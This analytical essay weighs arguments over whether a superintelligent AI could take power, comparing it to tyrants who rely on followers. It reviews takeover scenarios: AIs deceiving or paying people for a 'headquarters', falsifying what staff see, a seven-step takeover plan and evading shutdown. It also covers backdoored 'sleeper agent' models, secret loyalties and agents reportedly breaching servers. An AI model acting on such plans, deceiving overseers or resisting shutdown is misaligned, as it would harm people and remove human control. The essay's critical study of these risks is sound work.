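In La Boétie's chain of favourites and officials, 300 million copies of an AI could fill every post that consisted of planning, record-keeping, persuading or programming, but none could stand guard or repair a generator. Karnofsky illustrated the danger by asking how worried people should be about a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization through the internet. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but people could not cut off that planet's electricity, whereas the AIs would run on Earth in buildings that people own and could disconnect.

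Karnofsky recognized this and thought the AIs would therefore need what he called a headquarters, a place where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. They might get people to rent the property by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising to treat them well later. Or they might stay where they were and falsify what the company's staff saw, so that the machines seemed to be doing profitable work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

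Keeping AIs few in number might not prevent this. If human-level AI existed but people ran it on only a small share of the world's computers, anyone who could rent the rest could quickly create many copies, and so could an escaped AI. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

All of these plans begin with human accomplices. Karnofsky argued that the AIs would need relatively few, and that the landlord of a server building need not know who the tenant is. He expected some warning signs but compared the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win. One reader replied that an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people would have more reason to unite against it than the opposing sides in a civil war have to unite with each other. But the reader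 admitted that humanity has a mixed record of uniting against global problems. La Boétie's advice to stop serving the tyrant had a similar weakness, since it also depended on people acting together.

### From an internet connection to physical means

The argument still needs an account of how a program that starts with only an internet connection could affect the physical world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gave one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's companion website lists several ways under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* An AI could get people to help it by asking, paying, blackmailing or tricking them. It could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It could take over robots, or companies might hand it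 control of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it plausible that a superintelligence would need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

Parts of this case are not controversial. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says "powerful AI" could direct humans, order materials and direct experiments, all through the interfaces that a person working online would use. An employer would want an AI to have these abilities, but a misaligned AI would have them too.

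Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI's position with that of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that a ruler doesn't have to be physically present. But an imprisoned boss usually built up his organization while he was free, and his men obey him because they know others will punish them if they don't. He is a small-scale tyrant who rules through followers. The example therefore supports the sceptics' claim that an AI would need followers just as strongly as it supports the claim that an AI could get them.

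The laboratory route depends much less on people. Bostrom's book includes a scenario by Yudkowsky in which an AI solves a hard problem in molecular biology, orders materials from commercial laboratories by email, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to combine them. In the scenario, this is the first step towards machines far smaller than any that people can build. A tyrant needed hundreds of thousands of followers because each of them could do only so much damage. If one unwitting accomplice could start a process that continued by itself, the check that followers provide would almost disappear.

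This scenario requires the AI to design something that no human has managed to make and to get it right with very little chance to experiment. Intelligence may reduce the number of experiments a designer needs, but nobody knows by how much.

The book also tells a longer story about a fictional AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable explores many ways to gain power, then designs and releases a highly transmissible virus that at first seems mild. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a 40-minute video of the story changed some of Sable's abilities to make it more like current AI. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words. The most powerful models did not do this, though *Differences* calls it plausible within a few years. The difference affects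 the plot because people can read a plan an AI writes in words and may be able to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. This is a good answer to people who refuse to worry until they hear the exact plan. But both players in chess start with the same pieces, and Stockfish would lose to a beginner if it started with only a king. A superintelligence would start with very little, and the chess comparison does not show whether that would be enough.

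### A takeover without new technology

Some defenders of the argument have tried to make it without molecular machines, because many people stop listening when they hear about them. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* sets aside rapid self-improvement and superhuman manipulation, because they might run into physical limits, and considers how far speed and memory alone might give an AI overwhelming power.

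A more detailed version grants that a hostile superintelligence is already loose on the internet, that it is much faster than people and better at every cognitive skill, and that it can copy itself. But it can't make itself any cleverer, and it can't invent new weapons, new chips or any way of controlling minds. It has to follow a plan that an ordinary person could understand:

1. It makes money online.
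2. It uses the money to get people to do things for it.
3. It stops anyone from creating a rival superintelligence.
4. It goes on gaining money and influence, without provoking people into shutting down the internet to get rid of it.
5. It puts people who take its orders in charge.
6. They automate the industries and power supplies it needs.
7. It kills everyone.

Defenders of this version think humans would still lose, because the AI's advantages in speed and skill would let it use each gain to make a larger one. They argue that no single step is implausible, since people already do similar things. Criminals make money online, employers get strangers to carry out tasks, and small groups have often taken over governments.

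The weakest point is stopping rivals. Without new technology, the AI would have to stop them by hacking, bribery or politics, while governments and companies with large budgets were trying to build their own systems. If it failed, humans might have other superintelligences on their side, and the outcome would be much harder to predict. If it succeeded, it could take years over the rest.

Defenders also expect people to struggle to agree on a shutdown. By the time many people were alarmed, the AI would be paying some of them and helping to run businesses that others relied on. Even if everyone agreed, they might have trouble finding every computer running a copy. But the AI would need large data centres to run the many copies that make it formidable, and those are easier to find than a single copy hidden on a server. It could avoid shutdown by hiding on a few machines, but it would lose much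 of its power.

One objection is that a rich and ruthless human could follow the same plan, and none has yet taken over the world. Defenders reply that humans have one body each, need sleep, grow old and are betrayed by their partners, while an AI with many copies would have none of these limits. This is plausible, but much of it depends on the copies being more loyal than human partners. Societies may also resist this sort of takeover better than the plan assumes, for reasons that nobody fully understands, and the same resistance might slow an AI.

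Without new technology, the AI in this plan would gain power in much the way tyrants do. Until it had automated its power supply, it would rule through people, who could turn on it if they learned its intentions. It would differ from a tyrant once its machines could maintain themselves, because later generations could not expect it to die or its officials to desert it. The thought experiment therefore gives little reason to think an AI would gain power by new means, but much better reason to think humans might be unable to end its rule.

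### Gorillas and conquistadors

Defenders often support the argument by comparing humans with other animals. Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that humanity's fate could depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Others cite lions, which are far stronger than people but survive largely where people let them.

A lion would easily kill a lone, unarmed person. Humans came to dominate lions because many people worked together, made weapons and passed on what they learned over thousands of years. The comparison therefore supports Karnofsky's picture of a large, cooperating population better than it supports the idea of a lone genius in a machine. It also leaves out our main advantage, which is that, as Bostrom says, "we get to make the first move." People design AI systems and supply their electricity, whereas gorillas did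 not design humans and never controlled our food supply.

The comparison with animals does show that the stronger side need not hate the weaker to destroy it. Humans wiped out the passenger pigeon without setting out to do so. Stalin needed living peasants to grow grain, even though he let millions of them starve. A superintelligence with machines of its own might have no such need for people and might destroy them as a side effect of something else.

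Comparisons with conquest are closer, because both sides are human. A member of Grace's reading group offered Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, since each defeated a large empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spanish brought diseases they were immune to and led an alliance with many local rebels, who wrongly expected to keep a privileged position afterwards.

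Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that an AI would have allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one side and somehow in charge when the fighting ended. This reply defends the comparison but weakens the case for a difference in kind, because an AI that won this way would have relied on followers, or at least accomplices, who might still change sides until it could replace them.

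The conquistadors also had bodies, so they could take an emperor hostage and hold a city. A discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI covered both the European conquest of North America and how few robots, if any, can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. One participant expected this to change soon and suggested banning such robots so that computers would still need people.

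Conquerors have varied greatly in how much they depended on local people. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers. After many of them mutinied in 1857, the British government took over the Company's territories. In the first British colony in Australia, convicts brought from Britain did most of the work, so Aboriginal people could not stop the settlers by refusing to work for them. A superintelligence would at first be much more like the Company than the settlers.

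## The case that it would be no special threat

Sceptics expect a superintelligence to remain dependent, as the East India Company was, on people who could refuse to serve it. This is probably their best argument. They also argue that new knowledge comes from experiments, which fast thinking cannot speed up. Finally, they argue that an artificial mind would be a kind of person, and that societies already know how to live with dangerous people.

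### Power, materials and repair

*Robots will not achieve world domination* (Electronic Design, 2014) summarizes a Vox article in which the journalist Timothy B. Lee made the argument from dependence. He said that machines rely on people for energy, raw materials and repair. Lee accepted that robots might one day look after machines and each other, but he thought it unlikely because of what he called an infinite regress. Robots that could build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be so complex that they would need more robots to service them, and so on. Living things avoid this problem because they grow from relatively simple cells that copy themselves, and robots have no equivalent.

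The regress doesn't have to be infinite. Two robots that can repair each other do not need a third, and a large enough group could in principle maintain every machine it used, including its own members. Machine tools already make parts for other machine tools, though people fill the many gaps between machines. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to expect machines to become independent late, but not to think they never will. How late depends on the state of robots and supply chains.

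Lee also thought that relationships matter more than intelligence in gaining power. Scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies do not run societies. Any plausible plan for taking over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and he saw no reason why a computer should be better at enlisting them than a human scientist would be. He added that intelligence would lose value as it became abundant, while land, energy and minerals would stay scarce. An AI would be in a weak bargaining position because people own those resources, but if it wanted to grow, it would also have a strong reason to seize them.

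In a later exchange with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee discussed Karnofsky's picture of a huge population of AI copies. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million online workers, trying to build enough weapons to defeat everyone else. An ordinary factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Skilled workers would realize what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote Pacific island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and the American government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make rifles, but winning a global war takes heavy equipment. Lee admitted that a superintelligence might think of something he had not.

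His readers replied much as Yudkowsky and Soares had, that an AI could pay or blackmail people to do physical tasks for it. One reader pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers pick and pack items as a computer directs, so an AI in control of that computer could send goods anywhere without the workers knowing. Faked phone calls might then persuade the recipients to unpack and launch drones. On this view, an AI does not need loyal conspirators, because it can take over systems that millions of people already trust.

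Lee said he had trouble seeing how an AI would get from traffic jams and consumer drones to ruling the world. The examples show that an AI could easily find unwitting accomplices for small tasks, but not that many small tasks could together do what an army does. The larger the project, the more people might work out its purpose.

But Lee's scenario also makes the AI's task harder by having it build its own army in competition with every government. Governments already have armies, and many are developing weapons that can act without an operator. Lee agreed that people who put AI in charge of everything would be in trouble if it turned against them. His remedy was to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, though he conceded that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do so. One reader called this very costly because it would mean giving up much of what AI and robots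 could produce. Lee's argument therefore supports only the claim that a superintelligence would be no special threat as long as people kept physical work in human hands.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions could keep control even if AI did far more of the world's work. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. Similarly, a more capable AI would not automatically be more powerful, because it would also need access to money, equipment and authority.

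Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of superintelligence into three steps: AI becomes more capable, its capability brings it power, and people lose control of it. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in methods for doing that and would concentrate on limiting AI's power instead.

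They would do this mostly with methods that engineers and institutions already use. A company can give a program access only to what it needs, have auditors check its work, and set it to stop automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Organizations also test a system on minor decisions before they trust it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to run.

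In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect an AI to escape these limits by improving itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. This is a problem for Bostrom's account of a small lead that becomes decisive, because his formula describes how fast a system's intelligence might grow but has no term for property, electricity or legal authority.

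Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI would leave people far behind intellectually, because people can use AI too. Speed gives machines an overwhelming advantage in chess, but in few real tasks. For those tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people stay in charge of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most persuasion tests provide little evidence about the second prediction. In one, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which they gave to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

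The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were not talking about unaided brains, because people's abilities grow with their tools, including AI. This answers Alexander, but it means people's safety depends on the tools. A general who relies on a misaligned AI may forecast better than any general before him and still be deceived by it.

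Another reply accepts that intelligence is hard to define or measure but denies that this makes people safer. In *Human Compatible*, a book about the dangers of AI that *Book Review* quotes at length, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. Even if this means that "smarter than a chimpanzee" has no clear meaning, chimpanzees still survive only because people allow it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they accumulated the tools and knowledge that gave them much power over other animals. But a superintelligence would not have to wait for those to accumulate, because people have already written much of the knowledge down.

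The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the assumption that institutions will want to keep control. Companies save money and time by letting AI act without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval tends to become a formality, or a less careful competitor wins. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan also expects AI to take over most of the decision-making of an executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. By his own definition of power, an AI in that position would have a lot of it, even if a board of directors could still legally dismiss it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues on his website, Keep the Future Human, that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them.

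The gradual spread of a technology also doesn't show that people will stay in charge of it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Stalin also rose gradually through administrative posts until his allies could no longer remove him. Testing a candidate in minor posts shows how he behaves while his superiors can still dismiss him, and he may behave differently when they can't.

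Narayanan and Kapoor see deception of this kind as an engineering problem. Researchers can examine an AI's internal workings, which nobody could do with Stalin, and can use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit. That is an advantage, but it will help only if the methods keep pace with the systems. In their follow-up, they also argue that risks arise when organizations deploy AI, not while they develop it. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers in 2026 are a counterexample, because they were still being tested.

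The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs its own deeper analysis. That omission is reasonable in most discussions of AI in the economy, but it is a serious gap in a comparison with Hitler and Stalin, because armies and police decide whether a ruler can stay in power.

### Experiments run at the world's pace

An AI with plenty of willing helpers would still need to find things out. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch, both well-known optimists about technology, agreed that this would slow it down in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by the podcaster Walker. Pinker argued that nobody can work out how the world behaves by thought alone. To learn whether a treatment cures a disease, doctors have to give it to patients and wait. Deutsch added that an AI could not improve its own hardware without doing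 science, and that the experiments would take time however fast it thought. He considered runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the feared scenario.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a project needs D years of thinking at human speed and E years of experiments, one after the other, a mind that thinks s times as fast will finish it in

time = D ÷ s + E

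The table applies this to a mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as people do, working on three imaginary projects that would each take people ten years.

| Thinking at human speed | Experiments | Time for the faster mind | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | about 5 years | 2 times as fast |
| 8 years | 2 years | about 2 years and 1 month | 5 times as fast |
| 9.9 years | 0.1 years | about 10 weeks | 50 times as fast |

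On the first project, even an infinitely fast mind would only halve the time. The time needed for the third depends almost entirely on speed of thought. Pinker and Deutsch's argument is therefore strong in fields like medicine, where most of the work is experiment, and weak in fields where little of it is. AI research falls somewhere in between. Deutsch was talking about hardware, but programmers also improve AI by changing its software, and they test those changes on computers.

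An AI might also find ways to do fewer experiments, a possibility Lee discussed with readers in another exchange on Understanding AI. He said that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader suggested that with enough computing power, the AIs could simulate the launch instead. Lee answered that every simulation makes simplifying assumptions, and that only a real test can show whether they were the right ones. The real rocket might also behave differently from the simulated one because a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part.

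The reader pointed out that engineers know enough about skyscrapers to get a new design right the first time, without building prototypes to see whether they fall down. They know this much because other people have already built and tested a great many structures. An AI could probably skip most tests when it stayed close to existing technology, but it would need many more if it tried something very different. This counts heavily against Yudkowsky's scenario of molecular machines.

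The reader's better point was that a superintelligence could stay ahead of people without eliminating tests, as long as it did few enough of them quickly enough, and that it could run many at once. Running tests side by side helps when none depends on another's result, but it does not shorten any single test, so a trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years. In a similar discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader expected an AI to run its own laboratory with a few human helpers, since laboratories are already fairly automated, but thought that the impossibility of rushing many physical processes was a much better argument.

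Some knowledge is also hard to get. Lee observed that much of what companies know is in private files or in the heads of their workers, who can't always put it into words. An AI could ask them, but the company would probably notice if many of its employees got oddly specific questions from a stranger. Another reader questioned whether large organizations had been that good at spotting fraudulent messages.

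The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, in a talk criticizing the ideas of Bostrom and others, noted that people take years to learn what they know. He questioned whether an electronic mind could redesign itself without having to relearn everything at a human pace. Having to relearn might slow an AI that kept changing its own design, but it would not slow one that copied itself, because each copy would start with everything the original had learned.

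The main reply to Pinker and Deutsch is that taking over the world may need very little new science. Hitler and Stalin killed most of their victims by shooting, gassing, starvation and forced labour, and depended far more on organization than on discoveries. The takeover plan that used no new technology depended on making money, hiring people and winning political influence, all of which an AI could practise without a laboratory. It would also learn quickly from some of its failures, because an attempt to break into a computer often succeeds or fails within seconds, and an AI could make thousands of attempts at once. Pinker was much less confident about people who might use AI to engineer a virus, and said that nobody knows whether the defenders would outwit them.

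The need for experiments is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could go from human-level ability to world domination in a few months by inventing new machines. It gives much less protection against an AI willing to take decades. Even then it would help people, because waiting for experiments would make the AI rely for longer on electricity and factories that people controlled.

### Artificial people

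Deutsch has a more radical argument, which would apply even to an AI that needed no help. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he maintains that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a person. By AGI he means a program that can create new explanations, as humans do. He thinks such a program would be very different from today's AI. Programmers made chess programs stronger by having them consider only moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide to play for the most interesting position, invent a different game or refuse to play.

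If that is right, nobody could make an AGI completely obedient, because thinking of this kind includes reconsidering one's own aims. Deutsch concludes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that the remedy is the same as for humans, which is to bring them up well, give them full rights and admit them to an open society. He compares the fear of rogue AGIs to the old fear that rebellious young people will grow up to reject their society's values. In the dialogue with Pinker, he said that if AGI ever caused a catastrophe, the most plausible reason would be a slave revolt by AGIs that people had forced to work.

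Pinker disagreed. He thought a system's goals were separate from its intelligence, so he saw no reason why a powerful computer should mind being a slave. Deutsch answered that nobody in 1900 who wanted abundant electricity would have thought to look in the uranium atom, so a machine built that year to think only about approved subjects would never have invented nuclear power. To invent it, he argued, the machine would also have had to choose which lines of research were worth pursuing, which required values it could change. Pinker accepted that such a machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but not that it would need unrestricted goals.

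Pinker's and Deutsch's grounds for reassurance are hard to combine. If Pinker is right that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, an AI might serve people contentedly, but it might equally pursue something terrible without questioning it. Bostrom holds the same view of goals and finds it alarming. If Deutsch is right, no designer can settle an AGI's aims in advance, and people would have to rely on upbringing and argument. That leaves open whether great intelligence would tend to improve an AGI's morals.

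Deutsch has kept to his view of what makes a mind general. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes his public discussion with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked him about a future model, GPT-8, that solved the problem of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. But he also argued that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software, because human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and only then about acting on them.

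This leaves out the important case of a system that could design weapons, run companies and break into computers far better than any human without choosing its own motivations. By Deutsch's standard it would not be a person, so what he says about upbringing and rights would not apply to it. He would presumably call it a weapon, and he does regard weapons in the hands of "enemies of civilization" as the great danger of our time. But a misaligned system could do harm even if its owners meant well.

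### Could people keep up?

Deutsch thinks a superintelligence could not be as far above humans as humans are above insects, though some writers fear it would be.

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Some computers are universal, which means that with the right program and enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
3. The human brain is universal in this sense.
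4. Humans can therefore think anything that an AGI can, unless they lack the speed or the memory.
5. Technology can make both equal.
6. No AGI would therefore be permanently beyond human understanding.

Most people who fear superintelligence accept the first step. The second is a standard result in computer science that goes back to Alan Turing. Deutsch does not defend the third separately in the essay, but it is plausible, because someone with a pencil and enough paper can follow the instructions of any program.

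However, a person can follow a program without understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would make excellent moves without knowing why they were good. Deutsch, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, replies that every thinking being gains understanding in the same way, by guessing at explanations and criticizing them, so humans can understand any explanation that AGIs can. He may be right, but this is a theory about knowledge, and the mathematics of universal computers does not prove it.

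The fourth step also allows an enormous exception. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second for one human-level AI, a person doing one operation per second by hand would need about three million years to follow one second of its thinking. Pinker made a similar point about machines in the dialogue, saying that what a universal computer could do with unlimited time and computing power is a poor guide to what engineers will build.

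Nearly everything therefore depends on the fifth step. Deutsch argues that the technology that speeds up AGIs will also speed up human thought, as writing and counting did long ago. But he says only that technology can equalize the two, and the danger would come before it did. *Human-level is not the limit*, an introduction to the subject, points out that a computer can be the size of a warehouse, while a human head has to fit through the birth canal. It adds that signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain. An AI's owner can also give it more memory by buying more machines, and nobody yet knows how to do anything comparable for a person.

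Even a modest difference in speed would add up. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as people would do a century's thinking in a year. If people needed twenty years to develop equally fast brains, the AI would have done two thousand years' thinking by then. Pinker and Deutsch's argument about experiments implies that it would make less progress than that number suggests, but it could do a great deal of planning.

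People might try to close the gap by using AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Deutsch can rely on this less fully than they can, because he thinks an AGI is a person and forcing it to work for humans would be slavery. On his view, its intelligence would not count as an addition to human intelligence, so humans would have to catch up by using ordinary programs or changing their brains.

Even if people did catch up with a superintelligence, being its intellectual equals would not be enough to prevent it from dominating them. Tyrants have always ruled over their intellectual equals. Ukrainian peasants could think anything Stalin could, and this did not save them. The universality argument is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence would be forever beyond human comprehension, but it has very little bearing on whether a superintelligence could take power or whether people could remove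 it afterwards.

### Courts and copies

If an AGI were a person, it would be subject to the law, and Deutsch thinks the law could handle it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued, in an essay for the same book, that nobody could punish a robot, because it could store copies of itself and become practically immortal. He added that a robot with nothing to fear could not make a credible promise. Deutsch replied that running a copy would leave an AGI with less, because it would have to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware the copy runs on. Courts could also fine a criminal AGI, which would reduce its resources. An AGI that hid behind copies would be like a gangster boss who sends minions to commit his crimes and take the blame, and the law already has ways of dealing with such people.

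This works as long as the courts are stronger than the criminal. They can fine a gangster because police can seize his property, and they often convict him because one of his men talks. An AGI with servers in many countries would be harder to fine, and its copies might be less willing to talk. The cost of copying is a weaker check than Deutsch suggests, since a copy that earns more than its hardware costs pays for itself. No court could fine an AGI that had already taken over, but the same is true of a tyrant. The Deep Dish's *AI doom highlights*, in which a sceptic answers critics, includes the question of what people would do with a serial killer who thinks at light speed.

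Deutsch trusts upbringing more than punishment. Most people keep their promises for reasons other than fear, and he expects the same of AGIs raised in a decent society. In the dialogue he estimated that at most about one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much the argument depends on the difference between children and copies.

At that rate, about three of Karnofsky's 300 million AIs would be seriously dangerous, and the rest could help to restrain them. But children have different genes and are raised separately by different parents, so one bad upbringing produces one bad adult. Copies of an AI start with the same character, so perhaps none of the 300 million would be dangerous, or perhaps all of them would, depending on whether their makers got that character right. Societies survive their criminals because there are few of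 them, and there is no guarantee that dangerous copies would be few.

### Firms and states as superhuman agents

A related argument is that people already live with superhuman agents. A company can design and build an airliner, which no one person could do. A modern state knows more, plans further ahead and can do far more than any of its citizens. A reader in an online discussion of Bostrom's book made the same point about humanity as a whole, which is much more powerful than any individual. People manage the danger by not trusting one another completely and by limiting one another's dominance, and the reader thought they could treat intelligent machines the same way.

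One premise behind the fear of AI, as AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* states it, is that a group of superhuman systems with bad aims could take control of the future from humans. Companies offer a test of this premise, because many are superhuman in some respects and their aims often differ from everyone else's. If that were enough to take over the world, one of them should have done it by now. Competitors, customers, courts and governments have generally kept companies in check, so abilities beyond any individual's do not by themselves lead to domination.

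Lee drew a similar conclusion about AI, forecasting that no single system would take over and that the result would be a competitive economy much like today's. Pinker also expects ordinary institutions to keep control of AI. He argued that more sophisticated systems take more people to create and will be more subject to the usual demands on any company. A teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments combined. This is a good reason not to fear lone inventors, but the AI that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would come from one of the large companies.

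History makes the comparison less comforting. The East India Company conquered much of India, and the British government that eventually took over its territories was also a foreign conqueror. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were superhuman agents too. Other states stopped only Nazi Germany, and an enormous number of people died in the process.

Another important difference between such organizations and a superintelligence is that the organizations are made of people. A company or state can act only as fast as its members can talk to one another, it cannot aim to kill them all, and any of them may leak its plans, leave or refuse an order. Tyrants depend on the same people to follow them. The comparison shows that people can often control a superhuman agent made of other people. An AI that relied on machines and copies of itself might not have these weaknesses, and a government that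 replaced its officials and soldiers with AI might not have them either.

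## The case that the danger is a human ruler with machine followers

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that the AI itself seeks power. Some writers are at least as worried about the people who would use it. A tyrant's main weakness is that he depends on followers. An aspiring tyrant who owned an AI that did whatever he wanted could have it do their work instead.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence as a danger in its own right, and rejects the common view that everything depends on whether people can align AI. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger and could make it worse, since an AI that obeys a would-be dictator is far more useful to him than one that doesn't.

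*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed people to carry them out. AI could reduce that need by replacing soldiers and officials, by being secretly loyal to one person, or by giving a small group capabilities that nobody else has.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if obedient AI ran the state for a dictator, he could suppress revolts with drones and robots and would no longer have to keep so many people content. The robot soldiers Arendt imagined would have replaced only the people who do the killing, but AI could also replace the informers and clerks who tell a ruler whom to kill.

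A president could replace human officials with AI one department at a time, giving a good reason each time, so the change need not look like a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists several such reasons. AI officials would work without rest and, if people could control them, would not take bribes or build up power bases of their own. A country that kept human soldiers might also fall behind rivals that did not. Many people who oppose dictatorship could support every one of these steps, much as a dictator's allies, in Svolik's account, let him take a little more power each time.

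Davidson and his co-authors want AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law, whoever gives the orders. An AI clerk designed this way would refuse to falsify an election count even if the president asked. It could be a better safeguard than human clerks, who have falsified many counts, but the safeguard would fail if the president could have the AI retrained.

Machine followers might also preserve a regime after its founder died. A ruler can't be sure that his supporters will stay loyal, and he can be even less sure of their children. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that its officials always stayed loyal. They compare this to the way constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries. Unlike a scripture, which people reinterpret, a stored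 model would do some of the interpreting itself. Soviet officials ended Stalin's terror soon after he died, but officials copied from a model loyal to his wishes might have continued it.

### Secret loyalties

An engineer or executive might build an AI that appeared to serve an institution, such as the army, but secretly served him. He would add this loyalty during training, the AI would behave well in tests, and the army would buy it. The AI would then act for him on a signal or when it recognized an opportunity.

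Part of this is already possible. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment is evidence that hidden instructions can survive such training, but not that anyone could plan a coup with them, because waiting for a good moment to seize a government is far more complex than writing bad code on a cue.

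The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 had to approach other officers one at a time, and any of them could have gone to the Gestapo. By contrast, if someone planted a hidden loyalty in a military AI, every machine running it would share that loyalty. That person would not have to work for the government or even live in the country. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the systems, and politicians already in office, who might use their position to stay in power. They also note that a successful cyber-attack on an automated army could put the attacker in command of it, not just disable it.

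Armies can partly protect themselves by buying AI from several developers, so that one hidden loyalty would not control every weapon. They can also let outside experts examine the AI, whereas governments cannot inspect a general's mind in this way. But the experts would not know what triggers a hidden loyalty, and the AI might behave perfectly in every situation they thought to test. If AI systems helped build their successors, they might pass on a loyalty that the experts had missed.

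### Exclusive access

The leaders of an AI company have access to its best systems before anyone else does. Usually that matters little, because rivals catch up and customers get access within months. It would matter more if the new system could plan a campaign, break into government computers and design weapons far better than anything available to other people. The company's leaders could then use their own AI, without having to make anyone else's secretly loyal to them.

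A toy calculation by MacAskill and Moorhouse shows how growth could magnify a lead. Two economies follow the same path, with size e^(t²) at time t, but one is a single period ahead. The ratio of their sizes is then

e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leading economy is about 3 times as large at the start, 20 times as large after one period and nearly 150 times as large after two. With ordinary steady growth, the ratio would stay the same. So the result depends on growth continuing to accelerate, and it may not do so for long enough to matter.

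A company with a lead like this might build its own army instead of taking over the state's. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold a lethal drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth. They mistakenly halve the volume of each drone, but eight billion at the correct size would still just about fit if packed without gaps. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drone armies on this scale only after a burst of technological progress. The company would also have to make the drones without a government noticing, which would be harder than storing them.

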